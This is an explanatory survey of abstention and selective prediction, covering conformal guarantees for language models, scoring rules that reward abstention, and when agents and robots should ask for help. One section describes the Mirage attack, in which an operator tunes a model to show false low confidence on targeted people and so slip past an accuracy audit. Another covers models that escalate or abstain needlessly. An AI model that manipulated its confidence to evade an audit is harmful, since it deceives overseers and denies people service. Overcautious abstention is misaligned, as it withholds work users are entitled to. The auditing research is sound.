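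All fairness-aware rejectors have to divide a limited number of reviews. If staff can take 200 claims and the program sends them 30 confident flat-roof claims, it must answer 30 uncertain claims that staff would otherwise have reviewed. The insurer could instead set a separate threshold for each group, with the same 5% cap on selective risk, but equal caps can lead to very unequal rejection rates. The program is wrong on 3 of the 10 flat-roof claims in band A, so no threshold for that group would meet the cap, and the program would have to reject all 60 flat-roof claims.

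Error rates are also hard to measure in small groups. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed limits on disparity raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones, and proposes tests that adapt to group size. With 10 errors in 30 answers, the 95% interval runs from 17% to 53%, so the flat-roof problem is real.

### Is review a benefit or a burden?

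Jones and colleagues leave open whether unequal coverage is itself unfair. That depends on what would have happened to the same people without a review. The program is wrong on 10 of the 30 flat-roof claims it answers. Staff with a 10% error rate would be wrong on about 3, so a review would make decisions on these claims more accurate. A typical customer in band A has a 1% chance of a wrong automatic decision and would only lose by waiting for a handler with that 10% error rate.

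A one-day wait for review is worthwhile if it leads to a fairer decision, but a three-month wait may be worse than a quick refusal that the customer can appeal. Equal abstention rates across groups are a poor goal on their own, because they could force the program to decide claims that it often gets wrong. Comparing the groups' final error rates and waiting times is more useful.

### Low confidence on purpose

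An operator can also use abstention to avoid serving people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender marks them as "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow or demanding that many give up.

To show that this is possible, the researchers built an attack called Mirage. The operator trains a finished model further, aiming to keep its predictions the same for most people. For the targeted people, the aim is for the model to favour the right class only slightly, so that its confidence falls below the threshold. An auditor who checks only accuracy will find nothing wrong, because the model still favours the right class.

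| Dataset and prediction | Targeted cases | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points |
| UTKFace, age group | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points |
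| CIFAR-100, type of object | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It rises because the model's confidence about the targeted people is now far below its accuracy. The rise for willow trees is suspiciously large, since changing the scores of 1% of cases can move this average by at most 2 points. Either the extra training also changed other scores, or the test data contained many more willows. A more careful attack might raise the average much less.

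The proposed audit therefore checks each level of confidence separately. The operator first commits to a model cryptographically, so it can't swap in another one later. The auditor supplies a set of labelled reference cases. The operator runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify the calculation without seeing the model. The auditor learns only whether the calibration error at every level is below a public limit.

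For the small models, this took under a second per reference case. For the larger model that predicts age from a face photograph, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people. Detection got worse as the researchers removed those people from the reference data. A model can also fail the audit through poor calibration alone, so the researchers treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misconduct.

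Genuinely uncertain cases can also hide targeted ones. Suppose the insurer takes 20 claims that the program would decide with 95% accuracy and pushes them into band E. The program would then be right on 79 of the band's 120 claims, or 66%, only 6 points above the stated confidence of 60%. An auditor with a 10-point limit would pass the band. Checking the 20 claims on their own would reveal a gap of 35 points, but the auditor would have to suspect that group first.

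A calibration audit also can't detect an operator that withholds useful information from its model. If the insurer removes the questions about roofs from its claim form, the program may have too little information to predict the outcome of flat-roof claims reliably, and its low confidence scores will be calibrated. An auditor would have to ask why the form changed and how long customers with flat roofs wait for a decision.

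## How well do these methods carry over to language models?

The insurer's program has so far chosen between two labels. Suppose the insurer also uses a language model to answer customers' questions in writing, such as "Does my policy cover a slow leak under the sink?" A threshold on a confidence score works as before, but errors are harder to count. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a person or a program has to judge whether each reply agrees with the reference answer.

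Some questions also have no right answer. A customer may ask when "the other policy" runs out without saying which one, or why the insurer dropped flood cover when it never did. A better model could answer a hard question, but with these any model should abstain or point out the problem. If the calibration sample contains only answerable questions, the guarantee for a certified threshold doesn't cover unanswerable ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the models abstained on fewer than half of the questions whose right answer the researchers had removed. AbstentionBench tests models on unanswerable questions, while most of the experiments below use trivia questions that all have answers, and a model can do well on one kind but badly on the other.

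### Confidence scores for generated text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a probability. The simplest confidence score multiplies these probabilities, but this penalises long answers. An answer of 20 tokens at 95% each scores 36%, while one of 5 tokens at 90% each scores 59%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities corrects for length but not for wording. If a model divides its probability equally between "Yes, it is" and "Your policy covers that", each sentence gets only half, even though they mean the same thing.

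Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how many of the answers have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is a related score, defined as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples with each meaning. If 8 of 10 samples say that the leak is covered and 2 say that it isn't, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 0.69 if they split evenly.

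In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object that entropy describes the whole set of answers rather than the one the program would release. If nine samples give 30 days as the time a claim takes and the released answer gives 60, the entropy is low, but the released answer is probably wrong. They also point out that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. For example, a model that has learned the wrong excess for a policy will give the same wrong figure ten times.

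A program can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of the reply "true", a score known as P(True). Another option is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. P(True), semantic entropy and a probe all ranked answers better than the average token probability did. The probe was the most consistent, but semantic entropy was best for one model on two of the three datasets. Semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers to every question, while a probe adds almost no computation once someone has labelled the answers to train it.

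### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues combined an agreement score with conformal risk control. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes its most likely answer and then 10 more answers with some randomness.
2. The same model counts how many of the 10 agree with the first answer, given the question. This count is the confidence score.
3. Conformal risk control sets the threshold on labelled questions, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer that the program would release.

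The guarantee caps the joint error rate, on average over calibration samples. They tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA, which has short factual answers, and on Temporal Sequences, where some answers are long. They report that it kept errors within the limit on both. On the long answers, the method abstained much less with the agreement score than with token probability. On TriviaQA the two scores did about equally well, as one would expect if length is the main weakness of token probability.

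Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticise the choice of error rate. Users can see whether the model has answered, so they care about selective risk, which is how often its answers are wrong. The insurer's budget for errors still depends on the joint error rate.

### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer may be mostly right, and withholding all of it discards the correct parts. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing only the least certain claims. They start from the observation that a vaguer statement is less likely to be wrong. If the reference answer to "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" names a farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "in Kentucky" is also correct, because the reference implies it.

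The method splits each answer into separate claims and scores them, for example by counting how many of five alternative answers contain each claim. For each labelled calibration question, it finds the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims when those with lower counts are removed. If an answer has three claims with counts of 5, 4 and 2, and only the last is false, the lowest safe cutoff is 3. The method then picks one of these cutoffs by rank, as in split conformal prediction. With 19 calibration questions and an error level of 20%, it takes the 16th smallest. If that cutoff is 4, the method deletes every claim with a count below 4 from new answers and joins the rest into a new text.

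The remaining text is then entirely correct with probability at least 80%, on average. This standard is strict because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. But an answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee limits the share of all questions whose answers contain a false claim, not the error rate among answers that still contain claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true, but they found little benefit from it.

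The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. On short biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were entirely correct. Removing roughly half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised it from about 75% to about 90%. Over repeated random splits, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each split left only 25 questions for testing, so chance alone would cause a spread of about 8 points, and the experiment provides little evidence about how reliable a single calibration is.

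Deleting claims works better for biographies than for questions with a single answer. A journalist's biography is still useful without his date of birth. In one maths example, GPT-4 made a mistake in one of three steps and then gave a wrong total. Removing the false claims leaves two correct steps but no answer.

### Limiting errors among released answers

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies conformal selection to generated text. The user chooses a criterion, such as whether a claims handler would approve the reply, and "alignment" means only that a reply meets it. The user also collects past replies that people have checked against the criterion. Part of this data trains a model to predict, from several features, whether a reply meets the criterion. The rest determines the score above which the program releases new replies. The method guarantees that, on average, at least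 a chosen share of the released replies meet the criterion.

Two methods from 2026 target selective risk directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each confidence threshold and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy with 10 samples per question and split the data in half at random 100 times. The table gives their results on TriviaQA with the exact binomial bound. Coverage is the average over the splits in which some threshold met the target.

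| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage, 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 0 | 92.9% |
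| Vicuna, 7 billion | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 11.6% | 56.7% | 0 | 89.1% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their coverage is a poor guide to that of current models. The table still shows that coverage depends on more than accuracy. At the 5% target, Llama answered more questions than the largest Qwen model despite making more errors overall, so its semantic entropy must have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

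On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the larger Vicuna model had a passing threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, its error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%. When a program rarely meets a target, its passes tend to come from lucky calibration samples, as in the earlier example of the useless scores.

The experiments also depart from the theorem, which divides the allowed chance of failure among all the thresholds. They give each threshold the full allowance. Dong and Shinnou justify this as testing the thresholds in order, but that method has to stop at the first failure, and their published procedure continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. The measured error rates were mostly below the targets, but the theorem does not cover the thresholds that produced them.

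Xu and colleagues instead fix the share of questions that the model should answer, then calculate a lower bound on its accuracy on those questions. Their confidence score measures how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. Across six datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy on answered questions, at 75%.

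Their guarantee has a gap because the proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration sample as its true accuracy. If the confidence score is useless, the bound roughly equals the sample accuracy, which exceeds the true accuracy about half the time. An insurer would need to replace the sample accuracy with a lower confidence bound on the true accuracy.

| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee |
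|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | Share of all questions that get a wrong answer | On average |
| Conformal factuality | Share of all questions that get a text with a false claim | On average |
| Conformal alignment | Share of released replies that fail the criterion | On average |
| Dong and Shinnou | Error rate among answered questions | High probability, if the allowance is divided among the thresholds |
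| Xu and colleagues | Error rate among answered questions | Approximate, because the proof uses the sample accuracy |

### How a faulty judge weakens a guarantee

All these guarantees limit the error rate as measured by the judge. Suppose the language model answers 1,000 customer questions and its errors fall into the same five bands as before. Answering bands A to D gives 49 errors in 900 answers, or 5.4%, which is above the 5% cap. If the judge misses 16 of those errors, the insurer sees only 33, an apparent error rate of 3.7% with a 95% upper bound of 4.9%, so the threshold passes. If the judge instead marks right answers as wrong, the insurer loses some coverage but keeps its guarantee.

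Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore calibrate the judge too. They rely on a simple inequality:

real errors ≤ errors the judge finds + wrong answers the judge passes

A person checks a small sample to limit the last term. For the short answers in TriviaQA, counting how many words of the reference appeared in the reply made no mistakes on 100 hand-checked cases. On Temporal Sequences, the same test made 13 mistakes in 100. The researchers replaced it with a language model that rated the match from 1 to 10, and a cut-off of 7 reduced the mistakes to 4. By their calculation, the measured error rate is then at most 5 points below the real one, on average, so capping measured errors at 5% guarantees only that real errors average no more than 10%. The gap can be larger for selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions, because the missed errors are measured as a share of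 all questions. At 50% coverage, 5 points can become 10.

This procedure uses one labelled sample for the judge and another for the abstention threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) outlines how to set both on a single sample.

Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. Two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar, so this test may accept some wrong answers. They found Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters wrong on 12.5% of questions when it answered all of them. Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model to grade answers, found the same model wrong on 22.9% of its answers when it answered 74% of the questions. Those errors amount to 17% of all questions, without counting any it would have made on the rest. The two studies may have used different prompts and questions,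 which could explain some of the gap. An insurer should still check a few hundred of the similarity test's results by hand before trusting a certificate based on them.

The measured abstention rate also depends on how replies are graded. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a language model to grade replies as right, wrong or not attempted. On 240 randomly chosen replies, its grades matched hand-checked labels 97% of the time, compared with 84% for a program that searched for the reference answer and for set phrases of abstention. For one model's replies, the language-model grader counted 20% as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

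### Scoring that rewards abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None gave the right title or year. They argue that the way developers train language models would produce some errors even if the training text contained none, and that grading encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess.

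They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring answers accordingly:

right answer: 1 point

abstention: 0 points

wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

A wrong answer loses 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam, with t as the threshold. Moon uses an equivalent version in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing.

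The rule changes which policy wins. If the five bands describe the model's answers to 1,000 questions, the scores are:

| Bands answered | Right | Wrong | Score for accuracy alone | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 771 | 29 | 771 | 684 |
| A to D | 851 | 49 | 851 | 704 |
| A to E | 911 | 89 | 911 | 644 |

If only accuracy is scored, it is best to answer everything. With the target, answering band E loses 60 points because only 60% of its answers are right, so it is best to stop at band D.

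The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining, which a new scoring rule would not change. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If a model is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer the same confidence, it scores best at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 by abstaining every time.

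A second objection is that rewarding abstention can make models abstain too often. Xu and colleagues warn that it can make them abstain indiscriminately, and several attempts to train models this way have produced overcautious ones. Also, no single target t suits every use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. Stating the target in each question would solve this, provided that models follow it.

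### Do models follow a stated target?

Moon tested whether they do, using 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

On 500 of the questions, Moon also varied the target and added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, averaged over the 12 versions.

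| Prompt | No target | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the value of the target had almost none. Without the line, models abstained slightly less often when the penalty for errors was higher. Models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions, such as abstaining at a lenient target and answering at a stricter one. No fixed estimate of confidence could produce these patterns, which occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

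One explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by giving them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the target in the prompt, then asking whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the target to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Some of them still gave considerable weight to their own view of the answer, so the test didn't fully isolate the effect of poor self-knowledge, but the result suggests that it is not the only problem.

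Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon took each model's P(True) score, recalibrated it on labelled questions, and released the answer only if the recalibrated score was above t.

| Target | Model decides, with the extra line: coverage | Accuracy of its answers | Outside threshold: coverage | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
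| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold scored clearly higher at t = 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to tell which method was better, and at 0.9 neither scored much higher than abstaining every time. The recalibration also used labels from the same set of questions, and the shift problem affects language models too. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the outside threshold answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than never answering.

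Larger models may do better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, and that all four abstained more as the target rose, as they should, but scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the target was only 10%. Among the open models Moon tested, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 0.33 points per question at a target of 0.75, but it abstained about as often at 0.9 as at 0.5.

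A high abstention rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, because one line in the prompt could produce the same rate. A benchmark should also report whether abstention rises with the target and how accurate the remaining answers are.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterwards. R-Tuning trains the model to say it doesn't know when a question is beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those with higher rewards. Its standard reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

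Zhang and colleagues asked whether such training improves the decision to abstain or just the answers. They compared methods at the same coverage c and split selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r₀/c − answering gain − ((1 − c)/c) × rejection precision

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. The answering gain is the number of the starting model's errors that training corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils, divided by the number of answered questions. Rejection precision is the share of rejected questions that the starting model would have got wrong. For the insurer's original program at 80% coverage, r₀/c is 11.1%, the answering gain is zero and rejection precision is 30%. The result is 11.1% − 0.25 × 30% = 3.6%, as before.

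TruthRL's rejection precision averaged 84.3% over three models and three datasets. Applied to the starting models, a threshold on semantic entropy gave 84.6%, while one on average token probability gave only 59.5%. TruthRL had lower selective risk than either, but its advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers. Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers with built-in rejectors.

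This suggests training a model only to answer well and adding the threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this, using reinforcement learning to train for accuracy and a probe to produce the confidence score. The table shows average selective risk. Each row compares the methods at the coverage that the abstention-trained model reached. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

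| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The separate approach clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Its advantage over TruthRL is less certain. It led by an average of 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, but that lead came entirely from Qwen3, the only one of the three models built for step-by-step reasoning. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two.

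A stronger reason to keep the threshold separate is that it gives more control over coverage. When Zhang and colleagues changed TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage usually moved by less than 5 points. An insurer that wanted fewer errors would have to retrain the model and might get nearly the same coverage, whereas with a separate threshold it would only have to change one number. Neither approach was accurate enough to meet a 5% error cap on most of these questions. On TriviaQA some combinations came close to 5% or fell below it, but on the other two datasets no method got below 17%.

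Training can also teach a model a prompt's wording instead of the rule it states. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow targets of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to more than 90%. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose, but the same sentence undid its abstention too. These results come from one training method on one small model. Moon notes that other researchers trained a separate model for each penalty and did better than a threshold applied outside the model when penalties were high.

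Another option is to train the model to state an accurate percentage and use a threshold to decide when to abstain. Tan, Lin and colleagues show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) that a poorly chosen reward can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and it honestly states 60%, its expected reward is −0.24. It can get almost 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero. Adding 1 point for every right answer fixes this, because the honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.36. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues over a range of targets produces rewards that never favour a deliberate mistake.

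The methods so far work only after the model has written an answer, which wastes computing time if the program then withholds it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made this decision on maths problems slightly more accurately than scores computed from full answers. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement between samples and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

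The training method mattered a great deal. Models that Yang and colleagues trained to output the correct decision kept an average of only 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. But for maths, the researchers counted a problem as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts was right. A model can meet that standard and still get most attempts wrong, so an insurer with a 5% cap would need a much stricter definition.

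## Can an agent use such a rule to decide when to ask for help?

The insurer might next let a language model settle claims from start to finish. A language model becomes an agent when it has tools to act, for example to open a customer's file, send an email or make a payment. A claim may take twenty such steps, and before each one the agent can go ahead or ask a claims handler.

Small error rates add up over twenty steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty right only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To complete 95% of claims without a mistake, it would need to get each step right 99.74% of the time. In practice, errors are rarely independent. With the same average error rate of 1% per step, the share of claims completed without a mistake could range from 80%, if no claim had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell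 on the same 1% of claims.

Earlier actions also change what the agent sees later. If it opens the wrong customer's file at step 2, everything it reads afterwards is about the wrong person. The steps of one run are therefore not exchangeable, and a guarantee calibrated on single steps doesn't carry over to the whole run. The insurer can correct a wrong note in a file, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

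### A different threshold for each action

Chow's rule also works for actions: the agent should ask when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of asking. If a question to a handler costs £15, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost of an error | Ask if the error probability is above | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a note | £20 | 75% | 25% |
| Decide a claim | £100 | 15% | 85% |
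| Delete a record | £1,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Keeping backups can be better than having the agent ask before it deletes a record. If the insurer can restore a deleted record for £20, the agent can treat deletions like edits.

The cost of an error is hard to estimate because it includes the cost of any later mistakes the error causes. Suppose asking for help costs £15 and a wrong note costs £20 to correct, but one wrong note in ten later leads the agent to delete the wrong record, which costs another £1,000. The expected cost of a wrong note is then £120, and the agent should ask once the probability of error passes 15/120, or 12.5%.

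Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, looks at the whole task instead of one action. While a small model works, a program repeatedly estimates whether the model will eventually succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model if success looks unlikely. In a first test on programming problems, this method did better than checking the small model's finished answers, at the same cost. Both models were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), and the test did not involve asking a person for help.

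### Do language models choose sensible thresholds?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold as Chow's rule and test whether language models follow it. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment toxic. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

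The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. For two models from the same family, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, it was 53% and 91%. For Llama 3.3 it was above 100%, so that model tended to escalate even near-certain cases. By Chow's formula, a threshold of 53% implies that an error is about as bad as 2 escalations, and a threshold of 91% implies that it is about as bad as 11. An insurer that switched between the two GPT-5 models would implicitly change the weight it gives errors by a factor of five, perhaps without noticing.

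Some models made better choices when they were given the costs. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87.1% of the time if it was given the costs and reasoned at more length, up from 64.7%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision that was not in its training. But the prompt still included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training taught the model arithmetic that an ordinary program could do just as well, and the insurer would still need a reliable estimate of the error probability.

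### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used split conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
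2. The model chooses between the letters A to E, and the program records the probability of each letter. This avoids the penalty that token probabilities put on long answers.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the conformal cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, the method treats a whole run as one calibration case. The run's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step run got 90%, 35% and 80%, the score is 35%. A cut-off of 35% or less keeps the right action in the set at every step, while a higher one drops it at least once. If the cut-off is at or below the scores of 75% of runs, the right action stays in the set throughout those runs, and the robot can apply the cut-off one step at a time.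 Calibrating each step separately at 75% would keep the right action throughout only 42% of three-step runs if the steps were independent.

The calibration runs include only correct earlier actions, which is enough for the proof because a run that has already gone wrong counts as a failure whatever happens next. However, the designer needs many complete runs. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about four hours to label.

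In one experiment, a robot arm had to sort toy food according to preferences, but its model had only partial information about them. The target was 75% success. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, asking for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. When it never asked, it succeeded in 38%. These rates come from a 2023 language model and a deliberately ambiguous task. With only 50 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

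The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The proof also assumes the person always answers correctly. If the robot needs to ask two questions in a run and the person gets one answer in ten wrong, a 75% success rate falls to about 61%.

### Limiting harmful actions

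*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone, where a wrong tap can send money or reveal private messages. One model scores the risk of each proposed action. If the score is below a calibrated threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise a second model decides whether to abandon the action, reconsider it or ask the user to confirm. The researchers report that the system met its risk target on test tasks, including 150 harmful ones written by people.

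They describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own are harmful. But their loss counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, so it is a joint error rate. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, up to 2% of those actions could be harmful. The limit also applies to single steps, so if each task involves twenty proposed actions, it would allow an average of one harmful action in every five tasks.

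Feng and colleagues recognise that actions in one run are related, and keep separate stretches of each run together when they split the data. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates on whole runs, as KnowNo does, and adds checks that indicate whether the risk comes from the documents an agent retrieved, its tools or its final answer.

### Checking the finished work

If nothing irreversible happens during a task, the insurer can let the agent finish and then decide whether a person should check the result. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this design for companies that deploy agents. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold using half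 the cases and tested it on the other half.

They required statistical evidence that at least 76% of final verdicts were right, and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

| System | Accuracy with no review | Cases sent to review | Estimated final accuracy | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
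| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

The first two systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones better, so it needed less review. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower bound was below 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and during selection no threshold met the target except one that sent every case to review.

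A target of 76% is modest. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, so the agents would have saved the reviewers very little work. The researchers also worked from saved runs and did not have anyone review the rejected cases. Saved runs can be used this way only if the review comes at the end. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a question during a run changes what the agent does next, so a designer has to run or simulate the agent again under each rule.

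### Stopping a line of reasoning

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the question lacks the information they need. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) search that text for phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, their program divides the number of these phrases by the length so far. It records the highest rate reached on each answerable calibration question, uses these maximums to set a conformal cut-off, and stops any new reasoning whose rate exceeds it.

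The maximum turns a whole run into one number, as KnowNo's lowest probability does, so checking many times doesn't weaken the guarantee. With 19 calibration questions and a limit of 5% on false stops, the cut-off is the largest of the 19 maximums. The designer doesn't need examples of unanswerable questions.

The researchers calibrated the rule on school maths problems and tested it with 12 models on four sets of questions. The table compares it with a rule that stops reasoning when it gets too long.

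| Test set | Doubt rule: answerable questions stopped | Doubt rule: unanswerable questions stopped | Length rule: answerable questions stopped | Length rule: unanswerable questions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 4.5% | 32.2% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 20.7% | 61.5% |
| MMLU maths | 2.6% | 75.3% | 12.9% | 39.9% |

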